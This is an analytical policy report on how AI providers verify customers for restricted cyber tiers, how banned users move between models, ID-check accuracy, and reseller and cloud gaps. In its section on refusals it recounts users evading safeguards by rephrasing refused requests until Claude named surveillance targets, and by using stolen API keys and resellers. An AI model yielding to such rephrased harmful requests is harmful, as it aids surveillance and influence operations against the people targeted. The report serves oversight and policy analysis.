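| Chinese-language phishing group | Users wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek | OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model |
| Stop News | Users asked ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator | They apparently used another company's model, which OpenAI couldn't identify |
| "No Bell", a pro-Russian operation aimed at Africa | A user asked ChatGPT for image prompts for Google's Gemini and for changes to a picture that seemed to come from Gemini | The user was experimenting with different models |
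| Fake news in Bangladesh | Claude wrote at least 1,500 image prompts but couldn't produce the images | The user probably took the prompts to other companies' models |

Most of these people used a second model alongside the first because they wanted pictures or video, not because they had been banned. A ban may still affect them less, because they already have an account elsewhere and know how to use it.

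Two other cases come closer to displacement. In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI then linked to the same actor, calling this a "particularly striking illustration of how threat actors can hop between models". Neither company said when the actor started using Claude, so the actor may have moved there because of OpenAI's ban or may already have been using both. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) favored the explanation that the actor was using both.

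The other case is from Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Claude account that wrote batches of 50 political tweets meant to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. The ban, the return to OpenAI and the use of Claude seem to be connected, but Anthropic doesn't give their order. The case does show that a warning from one company can help another find a customer it had missed.

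Google and Microsoft could each have more evidence about such cases. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI welcomed threat reports from Google and Anthropic because OpenAI is "only one part of the world of AI". In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data through hotel WiFi that Anthropic also found in a Russian espionage group's work with Claude. This overlap helps connect sightings of the same group, but it doesn't show that the group changed its AI provider.

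### What people do after a refusal

In the best-documented refusal, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed the rejected plan. OpenAI found one of the report's hashtags on several websites and concluded that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

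It's unclear what replaced ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which the operation's staff ran on their own computers. One account that posted the hashtag had labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI doesn't think its models made them. Someone could also have written the plan without AI. The user kept using ChatGPT as an editor, so at most one task moved elsewhere after the refusal.

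In Anthropic's September report, people who were refused often tried again with Claude. A firm building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia negotiated milder wording. A user linked to China's security services failed to get a report on suppressing unrest, then rephrased the request and received advice that named ten citizens as targets. Rewording a request takes less effort than opening an account with another company. But this evidence is biased toward people who stayed with Claude. Someone who gives up after one refusal and gets the answer from a competitor leaves Anthropic with a single blocked request, which is unlikely to become a case study.

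### Open-weight models and stolen access

A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's access to Claude but didn't affect the platform, which already ran on local models. The case is therefore not an example of a customer moving in response to a ban.

The availability of open-weight models, which nobody can take away from their users, doesn't prove that banned customers will switch to them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably in China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT even though they could have run capable Chinese models at home. OpenAI says it can't determine why. ChatGPT may have written more convincing English, or it may just have been convenient.

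A banned customer can also get back in through someone else's account. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which thieves take API keys and login sessions from legitimate customers, and brokers pass them on to fraudulent resellers. One hacktivist ran a campaign against European political parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. Someone using a stolen key looks to the provider like the customer who owns it, so neither an ID check nor a shared ban list would catch them at sign-up. Some buyers are cheated as well. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic passwords.

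Another Russian-speaking criminal wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, apparently to find a way to access it. Every attempt to reach the model failed. As with the copying campaigns, a person who wants a particular model may try to break in before settling for a competitor's.

Nobody in these reports is in quite the same position as Mara. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period covered by its September report, apart from one copying case. The reports therefore concern people using general models, and none describes a customer who lost access to one company's cyber program and then joined another's.

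### What research on crime suggests

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades, which is whether offenders move to another target when the police or a shopkeeper makes one harder to attack. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. It found signs of this displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27% it found the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places the measure didn't cover. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare these effects with the original reduction in crime, any increase in nearby areas tended to be smaller than that reduction.

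So blocked offenders usually move only in part or not at all. The 26% is a share of observations, not of offenders, and it can't serve as an estimate for AI.

The comparison may also be too optimistic. A burglar who leaves a familiar street has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away, while Mara can open an ordinary account elsewhere in minutes and paste in the same request. Many offenders in the crime studies acted on an easy opportunity and might lose interest once it was gone, but a police officer whose job is to harass dissidents still has that job after a ban. Displacement is also harder to measure, because researchers can count burglaries in the surrounding streets but Mara can reach any provider equally easily, so there is no equivalent nearby area to check.

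The crime findings may fit trusted-access programs better. If a second company takes two weeks to review an application and asks for certificates and client references, switching takes much more than a few minutes. Enforcement at one company could also help another (a diffusion of benefits), as when OpenAI's tip about Kenya led to a ban at Anthropic. But if the second company approves applicants quickly and never hears about the first ban, the delay may be only an inconvenience.

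### How to measure displacement

No provider can see where its banned customers go. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period, to classify the attackers' techniques. To study whether the attackers moved to another provider, someone would have to find the people behind those accounts at other companies.

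Suppose company A bans 1,000 customers, and company B searches its own records for them. B finds that 150 were already customers of both companies before the ban and that another 80 opened accounts in the following 30 days. The 80 may have moved, but some would have joined B anyway. To estimate how many, A could pick 1,000 customers with similar behavior whom it had flagged but not yet banned. If 30 of them opened accounts at B in the same 30 days, the ban probably explains about 50 of the 80 new accounts, or 5% of the banned customers.

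The companies would need the date of each ban, the reason for it, and the dates when each person last used A and first used B. They would also need to record what the person asked B's model to do and whether it helped, because a banned customer does no harm by using B to write shopping lists and gains little if B refuses their requests.

Even then, 5% would be a low estimate. The match would miss anyone who joined B under another name, bought a stolen key or switched to an open-weight model. The most determined people, who matter most here, are the most likely to do these things, so the match would miss more of them. The 920 people without a new match at B wouldn't all have stopped either, since 150 of them already had accounts there.

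An email address alone is not enough to match a customer across providers. Persona serves both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it might be able to match customers who have shown ID, if its contracts and privacy law allowed it.

A study of companies would be easier, because they have registration numbers. After Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned firms in September 2025, other providers could have counted how many of those firms opened accounts in the following months and compared that with earlier sign-ups. The result would show how quickly customers with a real need for a model find another provider, but not how criminals behave, since most of the firms were probably ordinary businesses.

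## How much misuse do identity checks stop, and whom do they shut out?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much AI misuse identity checks prevent. Researchers have instead measured how often the checks accept fake documents and reject honest people. Even a perfect check would have let Mara in, because her passport, her company and her security key were all real.

### What each check can catch

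Someone who wants to misuse a restricted model can apply under a false identity, use someone else's account, or get approved honestly and then break the rules. No single check covers all three.

| Check | What it makes harder | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID and selfie | Opening an account under an invented or stolen identity | A good forgery, a real person who lends their identity, anyone who applies under their own name |
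| Business verification | Applying for a company that doesn't exist or that the applicant doesn't represent | A real company with bad intentions, a dishonest employee |
| Hardware key | Logging in with a stolen password | A key that its owner lends, a stolen API key, misuse by the owner |
| Monitoring | Continuing to misuse the model after approval | Misuse that looks like permitted work, activity in data the provider doesn't keep |

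A hardware key also protects honest customers. Without one, a provider might ban a tester for what a thief did with her password.

Misuse inside an approved organization is harder to prevent. Suppose an employee on a bank's red team uses the bank's access to attack a competitor. His ID is genuine, the bank exists, and he logs in with his own key. The provider could detect the misuse only from his requests, which may look just like a test that the competitor had agreed to. Background checks and a duty to report misuse lower this risk, but both depend on the bank.

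Employees who run the checks can also collude with applicants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require identity services to have controls against such collusion.

### How accurate are document and selfie checks?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two rounds of tests on commercial products for remote identity proofing. DHS divides the process into three tasks: deciding whether a document is genuine, matching a selfie to the photo on the document, and detecting whether the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a printout or a screen (liveness detection).

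The products did worst at checking documents. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS tested 12 systems on 1,000 real US state IDs and 1,000 fakes in the first round, and that a DHS official called the error rates "quite large". DHS withheld the exact rates to avoid helping fraudsters.

In 2025, DHS tested seven systems on IDs from Maryland and California and on fakes that its own investigators helped supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine IDs. Only one met the minimum standard on both counts. Its maker, Microblink, says the system rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs and accepted 0.88% of fakes. A system from Incode rejected 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.79% of fakes, according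 to Biometric Update. The worst system rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of fakes.

An AI provider needs a product that handles documents from most of the world, but these results cover only two US states. The first round had already found that accuracy varied with the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the ID. Most vendors stayed anonymous, so the results don't give an error rate for Persona, which OpenAI and Anthropic use.

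Selfie matching works much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reported that DHS tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers in the 2025 round. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine users. The median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the ID's owner. Such errors can still be rare. Shufti, one of the five best vendors, counted 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people.

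The results for liveness detection fell in between. DHS tested six active systems, which require the user to do something during the check, and 12 passive ones, which don't. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, missing 1.7% of them and wrongly rejecting fewer than 0.5% of real users. In the first round, with 660 participants, active systems had an error rate of 9% for users aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 or over.

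An honest applicant has to pass all three tasks at home, on their own phone. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested this whole process. A US government agency recruited 3,991 people, who each photographed an ID and took a selfie for five commercial products. Four products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of attempts, and the fifth wrongly rejected 53.1%.

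Fatima and colleagues also tested whether rejection rates differed between groups by more than chance could explain. For the product that rejected 15.8% overall, chance could explain group rates from 10.3% to 21.3%. The rates for Black participants and for participants with the darkest skin tones were above this range. Three other products had rates near the top of their ranges for participants with the darkest skin tones, but there were only 576 such participants and chance couldn't be ruled out. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than others. The product with the lowest error rate stayed within its range for every group.

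The study may understate the problem, because it left out people who gave up before trying all five products. It may also overstate it, because participants never learned when a product had rejected them, so they had no reason to try again with a better photo. The published results don't show how much fraud the products caught.

NIST's guidelines, which US federal agencies have to follow but AI companies don't, limit how often identity checks can make errors. An automated document check may accept at most 10% of forgeries and reject at most 10% of genuine documents. Face matching may mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. Liveness detection must let through fewer than 7% of attacks. The face check's error rate for any demographic group may be at most 25% higher than its overall rate, so if it fails to match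 0.6% of all genuine users, it may fail to match at most 0.75% of older users.

A product could meet these limits and still turn many people away. If it rejected 10% of genuine documents and then 1% of genuine faces, about 11% of honest applicants would fail at the first attempt, even if the liveness test made no mistakes. Fatima and colleagues found a similar rate for the best product. NIST also warns that every type of remote identity proofing is in some way vulnerable to forged images and video, and that live capture makes these attacks harder but can't stop them all.

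### Why most of the people refused would be innocent

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 50 of them plan to misuse it. Suppose also that identity checks stop 95% of those 50 and wrongly refuse 2% of everyone else. The checks would stop about 48 malicious applicants and let two or three through. They would also refuse 1,999 legitimate applicants, about 42 for every malicious one stopped.

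The checks are right about 98% of the time, but honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by about 2,000 to 1, so only about 2% of the people refused are malicious. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that an applicant is malicious, and other providers that copied these refusals would mostly be turning away honest people.

Appeals would help. Suppose three-quarters of the wrongly refused people appeal and reviewers accept 90% of these appeals. Half of the malicious applicants also appeal, and they fool the reviewers 10% of the time. The provider could also check only the people who want offensive cyber tools. Suppose this group includes 5,000 of the 100,000 people and 40 of the 50 malicious applicants, and the error rates stay the same.

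| Who goes through the checks | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious applicants stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, without appeals | 1,999 | 48 |
| Everyone, with appeals | 650 | 45 |
| Only those who want offensive tools, without appeals | 99 | 38 |
| Only those who want offensive tools, with appeals | 32 | 36 |

If the provider checks all 100,000 people, it has to review about 1,520 appeals, which would take about 500 hours at 20 minutes each. Checking only the 5,000 avoids most of this work, and the other 95,000 people don't have to show a passport. Ten malicious people then go unchecked, but they get only the general model, whose safeguards block most offensive requests.

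The percentages are invented, and 95% is probably too high. An identity check mainly catches people who hide who they are. If 30 of the 50 malicious applicants use their own names and no provider has banned them before, the check gives no grounds for rejecting them. If it stops 95% of the other 20, it stops 19 people, or 38% of the 50. Catching the rest would take monitoring, or a reviewer who notices something wrong with their stated purpose.

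The 2% may also be too low, at least for a first attempt. At the 10.5% error rate of the best product in Fatima and colleagues' study, the provider would initially refuse about 10,500 honest people. Letting them try again would help, since only one honest applicant in 1,000 would fail three times in a row if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failure. But someone with a worn license or a poor camera may fail for the same reason every time. More attempts also help a forger, whose chance of success would grow from 10% on one try to 27% over three independent tries.

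Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on the size of the harms as well as the number of people affected. One of the 48 might have shut down a hospital. Many of the 1,999 might have lost only an afternoon, but someone like Jonas, who lives on bug bounties, could lose part of his income.

### The Cato Institute's case against broad checks

In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued against broad KYC requirements for AI. It starts from the premise that Americans are generally free to do business and to decide what records to keep. Justifying a KYC requirement then takes seven further premises, and Cato disputes each one. In its example, a company that wants to buy access from an AI lab has to declare how many of its accounts will do cyber work and what that work is. The lab also keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days.

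Cato disputes the premise that certain transactions carry a heightened risk of crime, objecting that "cyber-related activity" has no clear boundary and could include routine software patching. A lab that faced penalties for missing a risky customer would flag every borderline case, and some companies might give up security work to avoid the scrutiny. The objection is weaker against OpenAI's and Anthropic's tiers because they list the permitted tasks, but Jonas's few lines of exploit code show that such lists still leave some cases unclear.

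The case for KYC also depends on milder measures being inadequate. Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded investigators and better security practices. These are reasonable, but the first two work only if someone can identify the attacker, and customer records could help with that.

Cato also disputes the premise that more information about customers leads to timely enforcement. It points to the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law that makes banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, even for customers they have known for decades. According to Cato, banks spend $59 billion a year to produce 28 million reports, which lead to only 275 investigations by the IRS, the US tax agency. Congress tried to reduce the reporting in 1994, 2001 and 2020, but Cato considers these efforts a failure.

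Nicholas Anthony, a Cato analyst, presented these figures to the US House of Representatives in May (Anthony, 2026), and his post for the Cato Institute (2026) explains how he got them. The IRS had not yet published its 2025 data, so he averaged earlier years to estimate a total of 2,631 investigations and concluded that about 275 had started with a bank report. For 2024, the Cato Institute (2026) reported 370 investigations and the same $59 billion in costs.

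The $59 billion comes from a LexisNexis study of company spending on financial-crime compliance, which involves more than filing reports. King & Spalding's *Potential Paths To Modernizing The Bank Secrecy Act* cites a later LexisNexis estimate of $61 billion for the United States and Canada combined.

The 275 leaves out investigations that began another way but used the reports. The IRS (2026) says its criminal investigators searched the bank data in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. IRS figures also show that at least one report concerned the main suspect in 88.6% of the investigations they opened. These numbers don't prove that the reports were useful either, because banks file so many that a suspect may well appear in one by chance. The share of investigations that began with a report may be a fairer comparison. It was 15.8% in fiscal 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IRS turns to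 bank data to investigate tax criminals*, and about 10% in Anthony's estimate for 2025.

GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, studied 11 banks and found that checking customers' identities made up an average of 29% of their cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. An AI provider that checked passports without filing mass reports to the government would avoid much of the burden that Cato describes.

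KYC also assumes that companies can tell risky customers from harmless ones. Cato doubts this because, as Mara's exploit request illustrated, a hospital's tester and a ransomware crew can send the same request and claim the same purpose. A check would therefore "filter for candor, more so than criminality". Bank customers already split deposits into amounts below $10,000 to avoid a report, and AI users could similarly spread their work across accounts and providers. Evidence from someone else, such as the hospital's written permission, partly answers this objection.

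The next premise is that companies won't collect more data than they need or misuse what they collect. Cato argues that the logs could reveal a company's product plans or its clients' unpatched flaws. A thief who stole the combined logs of thousands of customers would learn which systems are weak. Researchers and journalists who ask how exploits work might stop asking, or switch to foreign and open-weight models that no US lab can monitor. This privacy objection seems to deserve more weight than the comparison with banks, because the provider creates the risk for honest customers by keeping the records.

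The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato expects agencies to avoid hard cases abroad, where a US subpoena has little force, and to pursue startups instead. Large AI companies could handle the paperwork more easily than new ones, so the rules might protect them from competition. Cato also fears that the government would gradually turn AI labs into its agents.

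Cato accepts KYC in some cases, such as when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. The trusted-access programs admit more customers than that, but they are more like such early access than a passport check for every account.

### What imperfect checks can still achieve

Even if some attackers get through, a defender of verification can argue that the checks make misuse more expensive. If every account requires a different person with a genuine ID, replacing a banned account means finding another person. If an unverified account cost $1 to replace and a verified one cost $100, the person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts would have to pay $2,900 instead of $29.

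A rich attacker could easily pay the same prices. The operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba used about 3,500 accounts, which would cost $350,000. Verification therefore deters cheap, repetitive misuse more than well-funded campaigns, and it does not raise the price of an account stolen after its owner has passed the check.

Verification also makes bans harder to evade. NIST allows identity services to compare a new applicant's face with all the faces on file, which can reveal someone who has already enrolled under another name. NIST limits false matches to one per 1,000 searches, so 100,000 applicants could produce up to 100. Because a match might be the applicant's twin, NIST requires a person to review the result before the service refuses anyone.

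Finally, a name and a document number give the police or a court somewhere to start. They are most useful when the suspect lives in a country that cooperates. The name may also belong to a victim of identity theft.

These benefits depend on the records that worry Cato. A provider can't recognize a banned person's face or give investigators a name if it has deleted the data. Keeping passport details and face templates longer makes bans more effective, but leaves more for a thief to steal from the provider or the outside firm that runs the check. Limiting verification to the riskiest capabilities reduces this conflict, because the provider then holds sensitive records on far fewer people.

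### Who loses access

Some people can't complete the standard check. NIST's examples include people who can't get the required documents, people with disabilities, older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by natural disasters. A refugee who is a skilled programmer may have no valid passport, and she has few alternatives because Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs.

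NIST recommends that identity services offer such people a trusted referee, who is trained to consider their circumstances and look at other evidence. It also suggests accepting references from people who can vouch for the applicant, once the service has checked those people's identities. It requires services to give applicants an easy way to complain about errors and delays. OpenAI does not give its support staff a referee's discretion over Daybreak or API verification.

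Other people have the required documents but are shut out because of where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so a security researcher with a clean record in an excluded region may have to defend local hospitals with the general models. In biology, as Daniel's case shows, criteria that favor established institutions can have a similar effect.

Individuals also face limits unrelated to their conduct. Jonas, for example, is barred from the offensive cyber tiers. Individual Blue users need Advanced Account Security, even if they belong to a Business or Team workspace, but OpenAI doesn't offer it for accounts that an enterprise manages. Someone who applied with a work account may therefore be unable to meet the requirement and have to ask support or their employer for help. Buying a security key doesn't guarantee access either, because OpenAI currently excludes two TrustKey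 models.

Some people could pass the checks but don't want to take them. In a Cato survey that Anthony cited, 83% of respondents said the government should need a warrant to see their financial records. The survey wasn't about AI, but people who feel this way may also hesitate to give a chatbot company their passport and a scan of their face. A provider that counts only failed checks would miss everyone who left when asked for ID.

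Customers who have already passed an identity check can lose access too. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process for individual Blue users, corrected it, and removed access from the affected accounts. It acknowledged its error and apologized. Its public explanation doesn't describe the fault or give the number of people affected.

OpenAI told these users to verify their identity again and reapply. It reviews their applications under the current eligibility rules and doesn't guarantee they will get their access back. A researcher who qualified before OpenAI required hardware keys might now have to buy one, or might fail a check she had already passed. OpenAI could have let these users keep their access briefly while they verified again. That would have been fairer to people who had done nothing wrong, but riskier if the fault had let in applicants the check should have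 stopped.

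## Who checks the customer when a model is sold through a cloud platform or reseller?

When Anthropic bans Mara, it closes her account with Anthropic, but she may still be able to reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through a software company that has built a product on it. Each of these intermediaries has its own customers, and Anthropic may not know who they are.

### What each company in the chain knows

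A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, sells access to several developers' models alongside servers and storage. An aggregator, such as OpenRouter, offers many developers' models through a single account and API. A product company builds software, such as a tool that searches code for flaws, and passes its users' requests to a model. A product company may buy the model from a cloud platform, so some sales involve more than one intermediary.

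Contracts differ, but the records usually end up in these places:

| How the user gets the model | Contract and payment details | Identity | Usage logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Through a cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform, and the developer if the customer joins its trusted-access program | Cloud platform, and the developer if the platform shares them |
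| Through an aggregator | Aggregator | Aggregator, which may have only an email address and a card | Aggregator, and whoever runs the model |
| Inside another company's product | Product company | Product company | Product company; the developer or cloud platform may see requests under that company's account |

Suppose a small company called Northgate sells a code-testing tool to 5,000 subscribers. The tool runs on Claude, which Northgate buys through a cloud platform, and Mara subscribes after her ban. Northgate has her name, her card number and everything she types. The cloud platform bills Northgate and has its company details. If Anthropic receives any records, they show requests from Northgate's account and don't distinguish Mara's from other subscribers'.

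If Anthropic's classifiers then flag an attack on a clinic, Anthropic can block the request or cut off Northgate, but it can't ban Mara. Cutting off Northgate would also take the tool away from 4,999 other people. The resellers in the copying campaigns against Claude benefited from the same problem when they mixed copying requests with unrelated customers' requests. Northgate could give each subscriber a code and attach it to their requests. Anthropic could then tell Northgate which subscriber to investigate without learning the person's name.

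### How Anthropic extends its cyber program to other clouds

Anthropic itself approves customers for its cyber program, even when they buy Claude through a cloud platform. These customers apply to Anthropic, which ties its approval to their cloud account.

For example, an administrator at a bank that uses Claude through Google Cloud Agent Platform creates a free Anthropic account and signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal. To link the bank's Google project, she enters its ID and runs a command that proves she administers the project. She then applies for a tier with the same evidence as a direct customer. If Anthropic approves the bank, she turns on the tier for the linked project.

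On this platform she must also accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. She has to do this in each project, for every model and location the bank uses. A bank with three projects that each use two models in two locations would have to turn on sharing 12 times. The sharing presumably gives Anthropic the records it needs to look for misuse, which it would already have if the bank were a direct customer.

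The steps depend on the platform:

| Where the customer buys Claude | Tiers | What the customer has to do besides applying |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS or on Google Cloud | All three | Link the account or project first |
| Microsoft Foundry | All three | Deploy a Claude model, then link the subscription |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | All three | Link the project, accept the extra agreement, turn on data sharing |
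| Amazon Bedrock | All three, but for now only with an exemption from data retention | Link Claude Platform on AWS first, then Bedrock |
| Other companies' platforms that run on Claude | Defense and Red Team | Ask the platform for an enrollment link |

Anthropic lets a customer link up to ten Google projects or AWS accounts, and an approved customer can add more accounts without a new application. Linking an account proves who controls it but not who uses it, so Anthropic relies on the customer to keep other people out. In the two higher tiers, the customer may add only members of the team it named in its application.

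### Why access through Amazon Bedrock is limited

Anthropic's program requires by default that people can review the requests its automated systems flag. Bedrock doesn't support this human review yet. Until it does, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention.

Oddly, this means a hospital that is willing to let Anthropic keep and review its data can't use the program on Bedrock, while an organization that has negotiated an exemption can. This is probably because Anthropic has already agreed to do without the exempt organization's stored data, so it loses less when Bedrock can't provide a review.

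Anthropic expects to admit more Bedrock customers once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the planned storage in a customer's own cloud, is generally available. Until then, the hospital could apply through Claude Platform on AWS, which offers all three tiers and has no such restriction. The hospital would stay with Amazon but might have to change software it built for Bedrock.

Bedrock shows that a provider can't promise to monitor customers if the platform that serves them has no way to do it. If Anthropic had copied only its eligibility rules to Bedrock, it would have checked each customer's identity but had nobody to review the warnings.

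### Products built on approved access

As Mara's case showed, a company needs a second approval before it can use Anthropic's cyber program for clients. Each service or product needs its own, and Anthropic sorts them by how much control the client has over the model:

- In a managed service, such as Mara's tests for hospitals, clients receive only finished work.
- In a constrained product, clients use a tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. An example might be a scanner that accepts a suspicious file and returns a verdict. Anthropic accepts such products only for defensive work and only with data retention turned on.
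- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a security chatbot that lets clients write their own prompts. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

A managed service creates little need to verify the client's staff, because they never interact with the model. A constrained product leaves more room for abuse. For example, a criminal could upload his own malware to the scanner and keep changing it until the scanner no longer catches it. Anthropic asks the product company who its users are and how they interact with the product, but its published list doesn't require the company to check each user's identity.

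An unconstrained product would let Northgate give thousands of strangers the help that Anthropic reserves for approved testers. Northgate can still sell a tool that runs on Claude with the normal safeguards.

The rules for other companies' platforms look more generous, since a customer there can get even Red Team Access. The reason seems to be that Anthropic approves each of these customers itself. The customer follows an enrollment link to Anthropic's portal, applies in their own name and goes through Anthropic's checks. With an unconstrained product, Northgate would approve the users, and Anthropic would have checked only Northgate.

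### OpenAI, Google and the aggregators

OpenAI also keeps the decision for itself. Customers who want Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock must get OpenAI's approval by the standard route and then ask their Amazon account team for access. On its help page, OpenAI also raises the question of access through Microsoft's Azure but explains the process only for Bedrock, so an Azure customer would have to ask.

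OpenAI doesn't say on that page whether anyone can review flagged Daybreak requests on Bedrock. But it doesn't require data retention for Daybreak approval, so a security team that can't yet use Anthropic's program on Bedrock might be able to use OpenAI's there. A common standard that covered only identity checks wouldn't address this difference.

Google develops Gemini and also runs the cloud platform that sells it to businesses. It can therefore hold those customers' contracts, identity records and logs itself, and doesn't need to link accounts with an outside developer. But when another company builds a product on Gemini, that company is Google's customer, and Google may not know who uses the product.

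An aggregator can connect a customer to a model in two ways. If the customer enters an API key from their own account with the developer, the aggregator only forwards requests, and the developer's checks and bans still apply. If the aggregator sends everyone's requests through its own account, the developer has verified only the aggregator. A banned customer could then regain access with just an email address and a payment card, unless the aggregator requires more identification.

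An aggregator would have to join Anthropic's enrollment system to get looser cyber safeguards. Anthropic doesn't name the platforms that take part. If Anthropic recognized the registration number of Mara's firm, an enrollment link wouldn't help the firm, but the firm could still use the general models through the aggregator's account.

### What the US government has proposed for cloud companies

The idea of making intermediaries identify their customers came up for computing power before it did for finished models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, noted in 2023 that US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company barred by US export controls from buying these chips could still rent time on them.

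Egan and Heim wanted checks only for customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and could convert those hours into operations without looking at a customer's data. They would report to the government any customers that matched high-risk profiles. They would also have to work together to catch customers who stayed below the threshold by splitting a large job among several companies. This approach has an advantage over controls on chip sales because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

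Because the scheme left out people who only use finished models, it offers little help with Mara, who needs very little computing power.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule that would require companies selling infrastructure as a service (IaaS), such as rented servers and storage, to verify their customers' identities. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the checks would apply however much computing power a customer used. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) based them on a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly replace them when discovered. A second order, from October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

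Cloud companies would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who control a customer or own at least 25% of it. BIS let each company choose how to verify them and didn't require national identification numbers. If Mara is American and has no foreign co-owner, nobody would have had to verify her identity.

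The proposal was stricter about resellers. An American reseller would have counted as a provider, with the same duties, though it could adopt the verification program of the cloud company that supplied it. A cloud company would also have had to make sure its foreign resellers verified their customers. BIS worried that foreign resellers might not keep track of who their customers were, which would leave investigators with no one who could identify them.

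The BIS proposal probably wouldn't have covered an ordinary model API, because it applied to services on which the customer can run "software that is not predefined". Someone who rents a server can install almost anything, including an open-weight model, but an API customer sends text to a model that the provider has chosen and runs. However, BIS called its definition "expansive", and an API that also lets customers run their own code would be harder to classify.

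Some API customers might have had to identify themselves anyway because of where they bought the model. A foreign company that opens an Amazon cloud account can usually rent servers with it, so Amazon would probably have had to verify the company even if it used the account only for Claude on Bedrock. The same company could have bought Claude directly from Anthropic without any check under the rule.

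The think tank ITIF supported the aim but not the method. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. In an earlier round of comments, some respondents told BIS that skilled attackers would get around identity checks, and others said that foreign customers might move to foreign clouds. That displacement would put those customers out of the reach of US investigators.

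*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted or finalized. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left in place the 2021 order behind the identity checks.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS has since imposed a different kind of customer check through an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers advanced AI chips in data centers outside the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

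National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. A supplier has to find out how the data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't give enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

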